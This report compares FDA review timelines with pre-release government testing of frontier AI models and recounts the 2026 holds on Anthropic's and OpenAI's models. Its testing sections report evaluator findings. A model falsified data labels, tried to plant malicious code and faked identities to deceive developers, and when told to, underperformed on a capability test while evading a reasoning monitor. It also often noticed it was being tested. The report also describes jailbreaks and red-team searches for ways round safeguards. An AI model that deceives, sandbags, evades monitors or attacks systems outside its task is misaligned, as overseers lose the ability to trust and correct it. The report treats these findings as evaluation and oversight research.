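The figures come from the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. The 90 premarket approval cases include some major changes to approved devices. The FDA promises to meet the 510(k) goal in 95 per cent of cases, the premarket approval goals in 90 per cent, and the De Novo goal in 70 per cent.

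According to FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026), only seven of the 226 premarket applications that its device centre accepted for full review in fiscal years 2023 to 2025 were subject to the 320-day goal for applications that go to an advisory panel.

Many companies consult the FDA well before they apply. In fiscal year 2025 the agency received 4,502 requests for advance feedback on questions such as how to design a study, and it aims to answer each in writing within 70 days. The total times in the table don't include the time spent on this feedback.

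### FDA days and calendar days

An FDA day is a calendar day on which the agency has an accepted submission under review. When reviewers find a serious gap in the submission, they ask the company for more information, and the clock stops until the company answers. Suppose the FDA reviews a 510(k) for 60 days, the company spends 70 days running an extra test, and the FDA needs another 25 days to decide. The process takes 155 calendar days but only 85 FDA days, so the FDA meets its goal.

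Because of this rule, the FDA can meet its own deadline even when the whole process takes longer than its target. For 510(k)s received in fiscal year 2024, the FDA met its 90-day goal in 99 per cent of cases, but the average total time was 139 days, against a shared target of 124.

At the end of June 2026, 13 premarket approval applications from fiscal year 2025 were still undecided, at least nine months after they arrived. According to the FDA, none had exceeded its 180-day goal.

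Trunzo (2025), in a statement for the device makers' association AdvaMed, explained that the third fee agreement added targets for total time to reflect patients' access to devices. Those targets are now tighter, at 112 days for 510(k)s and 285 days for premarket approvals submitted in fiscal year 2025. The FDA and the companies share responsibility for meeting them, since either can cause delays.

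Device reviewers also tend to use the time they have. The FDA aims to give companies a first substantive response to a premarket application within 90 days. For applications from fiscal year 2025, about four in five of those responses came on day 86 or later.

FDA device reviews slowed in the first half of 2026, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. The agency cleared 1,669 devices through 510(k), slightly ahead of the previous year's pace, but the average time to clearance rose. The average De Novo review took 8 per cent longer.

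### How makers change a product already on sale

Manufacturers make most changes to 510(k)-cleared devices without submitting them to the FDA. A manufacturer must submit a new 510(k) if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it alters the intended use in a major way. Otherwise, the manufacturer records its reasoning, keeps the record on file, and continues selling the device. FDA inspectors can later read the record and disagree with the reasoning.

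In 2017, the FDA issued separate guidance for software, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change to an Existing Device*. A change usually needs no new submission if it only strengthens cybersecurity or only restores the software to the specification the FDA last cleared. OpenAI's September repair of image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and Luna would probably have needed only a note under the second exception. A new submission is likely when a change creates a new risk of significant harm or significantly affects how well the device performs clinically.

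The guidance also tells makers to compare the changed device with the version that the FDA last cleared, rather than with the previous update. Otherwise a company could make twenty small changes, each harmless on its own, and end up with a very different product that nobody outside the company had examined.

For devices with premarket approval, the FDA controls changes more closely. The maker files a supplement to the original approval, and the kind of supplement depends on the change.

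| Kind of change | What the maker files | When the change can take effect |
|---|---|---|
| New use or major redesign that needs substantial clinical data | Panel-track supplement | After approval, with a goal of 180 FDA days, or 320 with a panel |
| Significant change to design, materials or software | 180-day supplement | After approval, with a goal of 180 FDA days |
| Minor change that the FDA agrees to review jointly with the maker | Real-time supplement | After approval, with a goal of 90 FDA days |
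| Change to manufacturing methods | 30-day notice | After 30 days, unless the FDA objects |
| Labelling or quality-control change that makes the device safer | Special supplement | Before the FDA finishes its review |
| Change that doesn't affect safety or effectiveness | Entry in a periodic report | At once |

A maker can therefore add a warning at once but has to wait before removing one.

The consultancy Emergo by UL counted 41 original premarket approvals and 2,210 supplements in 2025, or about 54 supplements for each original approval. The FDA received only 215 of the 180-day supplements and 276 of the real-time ones in fiscal year 2025, so most of the 2,210 were probably notices and other small filings.

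Drugs follow a similar pattern, although the molecule stays the same. In fiscal year 2025, the FDA received 157 new applications, 280 supplements about a drug's effectiveness, typically to add a new use, and 3,454 supplements about manufacturing. Just under half of the manufacturing changes needed approval first, and the FDA's goal was to review those within four months. Companies could make the other changes before the FDA had finished its review, which it had six months to do.

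### Change control plans for AI devices

A company can improve a medical AI program by retraining it on new data, but requiring a new 510(k) each time would discourage retraining. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a change control plan, which lists future changes to the program. The company can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan.

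The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024. It recommends that a plan have three parts. The first describes each intended change in enough detail to be tested. The second sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the program, test the result and release the update, including the scores a new version must reach. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together. If an update fails its tests, the maker can't release it under the plan.

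Caption Guidance was an early example, from before the 2022 law. The program shows nurses and other users without specialist training how to move an ultrasound probe to take pictures of the heart. The FDA authorised it through De Novo in February 2020, on evidence from two studies. In one, 50 trained sonographers took comparable pictures with and without the program. In the other, eight nurses who weren't ultrasound experts used it, and cardiologists judged their pictures good enough for diagnosis. The maker, Caption Health, included a change control plan for later modifications.

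Under such a plan, the company might retrain the program on more heart scans, run the agreed tests and release the new version if it passed. The FDA would already have approved the method, so it wouldn't need to review the new version first. But the plan wouldn't let the company add heart failure diagnosis to a program meant to guide the probe, because that would change the intended use.

The plans matter because AI devices are now common. The FDA has authorised more than 1,300 of them, according to Emergo by UL. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) counted 86 between April and June 2026. Of these, 84 went through 510(k), which compares a new device with an older one, and two went through De Novo.

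### When each device resembles the last

A device cleared through 510(k) can become the predicate for a later device. Each device resembles the one before it, but after enough steps the newest may have little in common with the original. If the original reached the market before Congress began regulating devices in 1976, nobody may ever have shown the FDA that any device in the chain was safe in its own right.

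The best-known example is the ASR XL, an artificial hip made by DePuy with a metal ball and a metal socket. The FDA cleared it without a clinical trial, and DePuy recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013, Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced the chain of earlier devices behind its clearance and found 95, going back more than five decades. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, had concluded that the 510(k) process generally isn't designed to establish whether a device is safe and effective, and recommended replacing it.

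The FDA refused to abolish the 510(k) pathway. It argues that comparing a new device with a predicate, an older device already on the market, involves real evidence, because a maker whose technology differs must supply data and reviewers can ask for a clinical trial. In 2018 the agency conceded part of the criticism, saying that almost a fifth of cleared devices relied on predicates more than ten years old, and proposed to push makers towards newer ones.

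Newer predicates help if the problem is outdated technology, but they don't stop drift. They could even make it easier, because each device would be compared only with the most recent similar devices. A better answer is the route the FDA opened in 2019 for some well-understood types of device, which lets makers meet fixed performance criteria instead of matching a predicate. The 2022 law on change control plans adds another safeguard for rivals' products that use an updated AI device as their predicate. The FDA compares them with the predicate's originally cleared version rather than the version changed under the plan.

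### What carries over to AI models

The comparison with AI is most useful for product changes. The FDA's rules cover the kinds of change that make AI releases hard to count, including repairs, tighter safeguards, new uses and retrained versions. Even at the high count of 60 AI cases a year, there are only about four cases for each new flagship model, compared with 22 manufacturing supplements for each new drug application. An AI authority could copy the FDA's practice of sorting changes by their likely effect. It would also need the power to inspect developers' records, because notes in a company's own file give little assurance if nobody can check them. A developer can misjudge its own changes, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

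Model approvals could repeat the problem with 510(k) chains. If a regulator cleared each model because it was only slightly more capable than the last, it could approve a large rise in dangerous ability over a year without ever considering the total increase. A clear, fixed danger threshold would avoid this. The regulator could also compare each new model with the last one that had a full review.

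Change control plans would only partly suit frontier models. Caption Guidance does one job, so its maker can say what an improvement would be and how to test for it. A frontier developer can't list the abilities its next model will have, and those are what the authority would most want to examine. A plan could still cover routine changes, such as adjusting tone or fixing a filter, if the developer agreed to run a standard set of safety tests each time.

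Device regulation is based on a product's intended use, and this is where the comparison with frontier models fails most clearly. A heart valve has one purpose, and reviewers can ask whether it serves that purpose safely. People use the same general-purpose model to write letters, find software flaws and look up biology, so the intended use in the developer's application would reveal little about what a criminal might do with it. Drug trials mostly measure what a product does to patients who take it as directed, while testers of a frontier model also have to consider how someone might defeat its safeguards.

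The long timescales for drugs don't transfer well to AI models either. Much of the evidence for a drug takes years to gather because patients have to take it and doctors have to wait to see the effects. Testers can run many checks on a model in hours or days and repeat them on the next version, so AI testing doesn't inherently require a ten-month review. Some harms take time to appear, such as users coming to depend on a flattering chatbot, but a longer wait before release would reveal them only if people were using the model during that time.

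A drug can also stay on sale for decades after a one-year review, while OpenAI and Anthropic replace their flagship models about every ten weeks. At the FDA's standard pace for new drugs, a developer would have about five newer flagships ready by the time the first was approved. Even the average 510(k) takes almost as long as two of these ten-week intervals. The voucher reviews, at 44 to 55 days after filing, would fit between one flagship and the next, but they would take longer than the typical gap of three to four weeks between a company's launches of any kind.

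## How long do government testers have with a model before release?

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 invites developers to give the US government up to 30 days with their most capable models before other partners get them. Little has been made public about how long officials have had in practice. The clearest recent figure comes from a private evaluator, Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models and had three days with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's release in September 2026.

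### What section 3 of the order sets up

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to create a "classified benchmarking process", a secret way of measuring how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations. They had the same 60 days to set the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models reach that level, but must consult other officials, including the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

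The other was a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. Early access is meant to let defenders, such as banks and power companies, use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software before criminals have a similar tool.

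Section 3 has no step at which officials approve or refuse a release, and no instructions for what to do if a test goes badly. The order keeps the leaked draft's clause against mandatory licensing. Under a clause at the end, the order gives no one a right they can enforce in court against the government. If officials were still testing on day 40, the developer couldn't use the order to force them to finish, but it could release the model anyway. The 30 days are therefore a limit on testing time, with no decision due at the end.

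The designation depends only on cyber ability. Under the order's text, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was only moderately good at hacking would not be covered.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, identifies three ways the voluntary scheme could miss a dangerous model. A major developer could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the risk. The briefing also notes that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear what resources officials would have for building the benchmark.

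In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Liu proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, while the agencies would still make the final decision. Liu accepts that this would take extra time and money but considers it manageable, since the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. However, even a one-week independent assessment would take up almost a quarter of a 30-day testing window.

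Secrecy is useful because it keeps developers from training a model to do well on the test. But it also means they can't run the test themselves and have to ask the government whether a model is covered. The order lets officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so officials decide how much feedback to give.

### Thirty days before which release?

Under the order, the 30 days are counted back from the planned release to other trusted partners, which may come well before the public can use the model. News reports often shorten the rule to 30 days before release.

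The order's "up to 30 days" sets a maximum for how long officials have a model before trusted partners do, but no minimum. A developer could comply by giving the government access on 1 October, partners on 31 October and the public on 30 November. Officials would then have 30 days before partners and 60 days before the public. The developer could also comply by giving partners access on 4 October and the public on 10 October, which would leave officials three days before partners and nine before the public.

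GPT-6 Astra reached the public only days after it reached partners, so 30 days before the partner release was nearly the same date as 30 days before the public release. When a model stays with selected partners for months, those dates are months apart.

The order also has no rule for counting the 30 days when a developer plans no partner stage. The sensible reading is that they would end at public release, but a developer could argue that the provision doesn't apply.

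The final executive order cut the window from the 90 days in the leaked draft, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft. Ninety days would have been longer than the typical gap between new flagship models at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The framework that the White House kept private

Officials finished the voluntary framework in August and showed it to selected companies at the White House. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that companies outside the meetings would not see its contents. It was also unclear who the trusted partners would be and whether they could include foreign governments.

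What outsiders know about it comes mainly from people briefed at those meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but has no clear definition of either "state of the art" or "national security risk". (A closed-source model is one that people can use only through the developer or its partners, because the developer doesn't let them download it.)

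That definition differs from the one in the order, which doesn't distinguish between open and closed models and makes cyber ability the test. The reported framework excludes open models, while the phrase "national security risks" could cover biology as well as hacking. On safety grounds, the case for testing before release is stronger for open models than for closed ones, because a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Excluding open models may matter less while the best models are closed, but it would matter a great deal if an open model caught up.

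Under the framework, officials would keep the model in a high-security environment during the 30 days, limit which employees could use it and keep detailed logs of who did. Several parts of the administration would review the model, with no single office in charge. The security measures would protect a valuable commercial secret from theft, but setting them up and coordinating several agencies would presumably use some of the testing time.

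Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they planned to release. This makes the results more relevant but leaves less time for testing. If a developer finishes a model ten days before its planned launch, officials can have the near-final version for at most ten days unless the developer delays the launch. They could start earlier on a rougher version and repeat the most important tests on the final one, though this would duplicate some work.

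### The agreements behind CAISI's and AISI's tests

CAISI was testing models long before the order. The first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, gave CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), access to major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service points out that the agreements did not provide for publishing the results.

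NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced three more agreements in May 2026, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers with agreements to five. NIST also said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI plan. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

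Developers often give CAISI a model with its safeguards reduced or removed. By May, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that developers had not released. NIST gave that figure just after mentioning testing both before and after release, so it may include some tests of models already on the market. NIST did not say how long the evaluations took.

The relationship between these agreements and the order is unsettled. In May, NIST described CAISI as the industry's main government contact for testing. The order, issued a month later, gave the NSA the decision on covered models, made the Commerce Department one of several bodies to consult, and didn't name CAISI. A developer with a new model could therefore have to deal with two sets of government testers working under different terms.

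Developers also send models to AISI in Britain. In September 2026 the US government reportedly asked to test new models before AISI does. AISI would then have less time to test each model before release, unless developers shared their models earlier or delayed the launch. Both governments could test at the same time instead, but the US would then lose its head start.

### Testing windows on record

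The table lists outside tests of three OpenAI models. "Undisclosed" means that OpenAI's published account of the test gives no length or does not identify the version. The table leaves out Anthropic and Google, so it can't show whether OpenAI allows more or less time than they do.

| Model and release date | Tester | Time before release | Version tested | Subject of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
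| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | Near-final, with reasoning visible for 2 days | Deception and sabotage |
| GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI | Undisclosed, but "limited" | Undisclosed | Obeying limits, and how easily people could monitor the model |
| GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio | Undisclosed | Pre-release and helpful-only checkpoints, and two set-ups with safeguards | Biology skills and safeguards |
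| GPT-6 Astra | Irregular | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Hacking skills |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | Undisclosed | Checkpoint with safeguards | Resistance to malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files |
| GPT-6 Astra | Four private red-teaming organisations | Undisclosed | Model with safeguards, through a testing interface | Ways round the safeguards |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | UK AISI | 6 hours of work to find one flaw; not the whole window | Safeguards before OpenAI's final changes | Hacking skills and safeguards |
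| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 1 week | An earlier checkpoint | Ability to work without supervision |

The Astra entries come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The GPT-5.5 entry comes from *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. The GPT-4.5 entry comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests how well models carry out long tasks on their own.

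The table gives access times in days for only two evaluators, both private, so they do not establish three days as the normal government window. For government testers, it lists only AISI's remark that its time with Astra was limited and six hours of work on one part of the GPT-5.5 tests. Across the industry, outside reviewers have had anywhere from no time before release to more than 20 working days.

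Testing windows were already short in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers less than a week with o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester told the paper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. Testers now have better automated tools, so work that took two months in 2023 might take much less time today. But models can also do far more, so testers have more to check.

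Anthropic uses some of the same outside testers. METR examined Fable 5, and Anthropic reported that the results agreed with its own view that the model remained well below the company's human engineers at AI research. Anthropic reported a similar result from METR for Fable 5.1. METR also contributed a report on Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz covers in his review of the model's system card. Anthropic says AISI tested Claude Opus 5 on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks.

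### What testers can do in a few days

A few days is enough to run tens of thousands of automated tests. Apollo had a three-day window with Astra and made at least 30,000 runs on one task, in which the model had to label data for research into the welfare of AI models. The task was one of six simulated situations designed to tempt a model into deception or sabotage. OpenAI reports that Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo found no false labels in another 20,000 runs where the instructions explained how bad data would harm the models.

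Runs like these go quickly because a program can start thousands at once and another can do much of the scoring. People still need time to design the situations, read unusual results and decide what they mean. Apollo could see Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, for only two days. Without that reasoning, testers can see that a model did something odd but may have little idea why.

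AISI built a new test for Astra, based on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source software. It gave the model hard hacking exercises and made it look as though someone had left the internet connected by mistake. Other AI models simulated the network, so Astra couldn't harm anyone. In some runs, Astra tried to slip malicious code into software outside the exercise and invented fake identities to deceive the developers. This happened in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly prohibited using it. With a short test, AISI therefore found both a problem and a change of wording that greatly reduced it.

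AISI also found that, without writing out its reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that take a skilled person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. The better a model is at working without written reasoning, the less the people monitoring it can learn from the reasoning it does write.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, measured Astra's skills with OpenAI's filters off, using a helpful-only checkpoint for part of the testing. It then tested a version with safeguards. That version refused about 83 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, compared with 66 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and answered 95 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 99 per cent for Sol.

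Irregular, a security company, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target (one with strong defences switched on).

OpenAI's own experts got further than Irregular. They gave Astra up to 64 helper agents and web access, and let it work on its own for long stretches. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a widely used browser, but the experts then found that their copy lacked some of the usual defences. Adapting the attack to the official version took another 12 hours. Irregular tested without internet access and used different tasks, so time probably isn't the only reason for the difference. Still, 41 hours is more than half of a three-day window, and a tester who had to stop after a day would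 have seen neither attack work.

Developers also have more computing power than testers. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated search for ways round Astra's safeguards used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on a single A100, an older Nvidia AI chip. A tester would need nearly 2,800 of these chips running nonstop to do that much in three days. A few extra days would do little to make up the difference unless the developer also provided the computing power.

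The four private red-teaming organisations, which attack the model as a criminal would, could see in their testing interface which layer of safeguards had blocked an attempt, and most had experience from earlier OpenAI launches. None found a bypass that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. Experienced testers can start quickly and so get more done in a short window, though they may also keep looking for the kinds of weakness they already know.

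### What testers could not do

AISI did not finish testing whether people could monitor Astra during agentic work, meaning tasks the model carries out over many steps with tools. It completed four simpler tests, whose results suggested that Astra had abilities that could help it avoid monitoring. AISI did not test whether Astra could actually do so, and made no claim about it. It also said that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis. OpenAI ran its own tests and found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to. Outsiders therefore have to rely mostly on the developer's own work for one of the most worrying questions about the model.

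Some of AISI's work continued past the launch. When OpenAI published the system card, AISI was still investigating whether Astra had attacked the simulated software because it had worked out that nothing was real. This matters because a model that attacks only targets it knows are fake is much less dangerous than one that would attack real ones. But Astra could also be wrong about which targets are fake, as AISI noted models from other developers had been in earlier security incidents.

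AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a way around the safeguards that works for many kinds of forbidden request. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that outside testers had confirmed the fix. But AISI could not properly test the final configuration, and Transformer objected that the public therefore didn't know whether the safeguards were good enough. To be useful, a testing window must be long enough for the developer to fix what testers find and for the testers to try again. If they find a flaw on the last day, the developer must either delay the launch or release a fix that they haven't checked.

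Apollo found low rates of bad behaviour but concluded that they weren't substantial evidence about Astra in either direction, because testing time was so short and the model so often showed awareness of being tested. Its reasoning showed this awareness in about 41 per cent of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting and 51 per cent at the highest. More days would have let Apollo build more realistic situations, but the model might still have detected that they were tests.

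A model can also hide its abilities. OpenAI told Astra to deliberately do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. Its score fell from about 85 per cent to 69 per cent. A monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate mistakes, though it had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it hides its abilities unprompted. But OpenAI acknowledged that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to hide them. Government testers therefore need other evidence before they can trust a low score.

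Missing information can also limit what testers learn in the time they have. Apollo had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of being tested with that of the older GPT-5.5. AISI found that up to 80 per cent of the reasoning summaries were missing in long simulated hacking tasks. METR spent its week with GPT-4.5 testing an earlier checkpoint, although OpenAI supplied some technical background to help it interpret the results.

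Testers may not be free to publish what they find, either. METR examined GPT-5 in 2025 under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its public report. METR disclosed this at the top of the report and said no other report on its website had needed such approval. Developers have reasons for some of these limits, because wider access makes a model easier to steal and technical details can help competitors. Secure premises and strict confidentiality rules can reduce those risks, and government testers can provide them more easily than most private testers can.

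## What happened when the US government held back models in 2026?

In June 2026, US officials held back the newest models of two developers. A Commerce Department order led Anthropic to take Fable 5 off the market for 19 days, and OpenAI delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 by 13 days at the White House's request. Officials published no standard in either case, and critics say the two holds created a licensing system that Congress never voted for.

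| What happened | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 on general release before its withdrawal | 9 to 12 June | 3 |
| Mythos 5 unavailable to approved US organisations | 12 to 26 June | 14 |
| Export controls in force on both models | 12 to 30 June | 18 |
| Fable 5 unavailable to the public | 12 June to 1 July | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 available only to selected partners | 26 June to 9 July | 13 |

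The Anthropic dates come from the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The controls lasted 18 days, which many accounts give as the time the models were offline, but public access returned a day after the controls ended.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was open to everyone. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners for defensive security work. At 5:21 pm that Friday, Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to have a licence to provide either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for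 everyone.

The order followed a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), Amazon's researchers reportedly found a jailbreak for Fable 5, and the company's chief executive told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. Lutnick's letter went out about a day later.

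The two sides describe the jailbreak differently. According to Anthropic, the researchers got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic called this routine defensive work and said that every other model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) contrasts this with the account of David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Outsiders can't resolve the disagreement without the technical details.

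Officials also gave other reasons. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* relays a single source's claim that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this claim with the company. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* recounts that one official told Axios the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems.

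These reasons need different remedies. A developer can patch a jailbreak and can partly address foreign spying by checking its customers. But if the problem was the government's own defences, Anthropic could not have shortened the wait by changing the model.

Lutnick eased the restrictions in two steps, without a published threshold for either. On 26 June he wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The version with fewer safeguards came back first because officials knew who would be using it. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew all the controls, citing his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

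In between, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, and CyberScoop expected it to make Fable 5 harder to use for defending networks. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that had prompted the ban.

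Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable future models and their safeguards, send staff to work beside the testers, provide computing power, and report serious jailbreaks quickly.

Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reports that one source thought an agreed scale for the severity of jailbreaks might have avoided the export controls. Anthropic has since started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily they could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same things, but a regulator would want its own staff to do the scoring.

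The harm from the shutdown is hard to measure in money. Anthropic said the government was recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that one business customer sued, claiming "existential" harm. A plaintiff has reason to describe the damage in strong terms, and Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. But the harm extended beyond Anthropic's customers. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed the company in an open letter.

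The longer-term harm could be greater. William Reinsch, who once ran the Commerce Department's export controls, warns in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls push buyers towards foreign suppliers and encourage other countries to develop alternatives. He thinks loose controls are dangerous too, and he doubts that any technical fix lasts. The benefit of the June shutdown is just as hard to measure, because there is no record of attacks it may have prevented.

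### GPT-5.6

Before OpenAI's model was public, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, both part of the White House, asked the company to release it first to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. Two days before the limited release, Lutnick discussed the model with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

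The reason, according to the same source, was that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. A developer can't easily test its model against that standard, because it is a comparison with another company's model. The comparison had some basis, since OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that Sol, the company's new flagship, was competitive with Mythos Preview on one hacking benchmark while producing about a third as much text. But Sol fell short of OpenAI's highest danger threshold for cyber ability. It found bugs in Chromium and Firefox, and some of the building blocks of an attack, but didn't produce a complete working attack on its own.

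The hold also covered Terra and Luna, the two smaller models in the family. OpenAI described Terra, the middle model, as competitive with GPT-5.5, which had been public since April. All three models had improved at exploiting software flaws, so there was some reason to test them together, but nobody explained publicly why Terra and Luna had to wait as long as Sol.

About 20 partners got access on 26 June, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet*. Accounts differ on how much say the government had over the list. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with officials. It told Fortune that it supplied names and the government gave feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). Bloomberg described officials approving access customer by customer, according to The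 Next Web (2026).

CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced that all three models would go on general release on 9 July. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but gave no details (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). The public knows what Anthropic changed with Fable 5, but in OpenAI's case the testers may have found a serious problem or a string of small ones.

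Altman had written on X that OpenAI planned an open launch for 26 June, so 13 days is a fair measure of the delay. GPT-6 Astra overtook Sol 56 days after Sol's general release. If Astra would have arrived on the same date anyway, the hold took away almost a fifth of the time Sol would have had as OpenAI's best public model. OpenAI objected that the arrangement kept its best tools from users, businesses and people defending networks. But nobody lost a service they already relied on, so the hold probably did much less harm per day than the withdrawal of Fable 5.

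### Why two holds are weak evidence about routine approval

The record doesn't show whether officials delayed the later flagships (GPT-6 Astra in September, the Gemini 4 models in October and November, and Fable 5.2 in November). Most of the detailed reporting on the holds dates from before those launches. Release dates don't help much, because they don't show when a model was ready. An official could ask for a delay by phone, and the public would hear of it only if the company or an official talked. I therefore wouldn't take the lack of reports as a sign that the holds had stopped.

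The figures of 13 and 18 days also don't measure how long a US review takes. The 18 days included investigating Amazon's report, training and testing a new classifier, and negotiating with several agencies. A routine process might be faster, since Altman expected the next one to be "much smoother", but it could easily be slower. According to a person close to Anthropic, its technical staff met officials virtually every day at the start of the dispute, and two cabinet secretaries took part in OpenAI's talks. Few models in a year could get that much attention, especially from CAISI, which has about 30 staff by Rasser's estimate.

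Officials picked these models because the models alarmed them. The two cases are therefore very weak evidence of how often an authority would refuse or change an ordinary model, or how quickly it could approve one.

These events suggest that approving a model before release wouldn't settle whether it should stay available. Both the US and Britain reviewed Fable 5 before its launch, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank, and a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release. Yet one official said that the administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause it. Both accounts could be true if different parts of the government disagreed, or if the request to pause came after the launch. Amazon's report arrived after officials had tested the model. Either the testers had missed a serious jailbreak, or the jailbreak was minor and other officials overruled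 the testers on thin evidence. An approval system would also need rules for reopening decisions.

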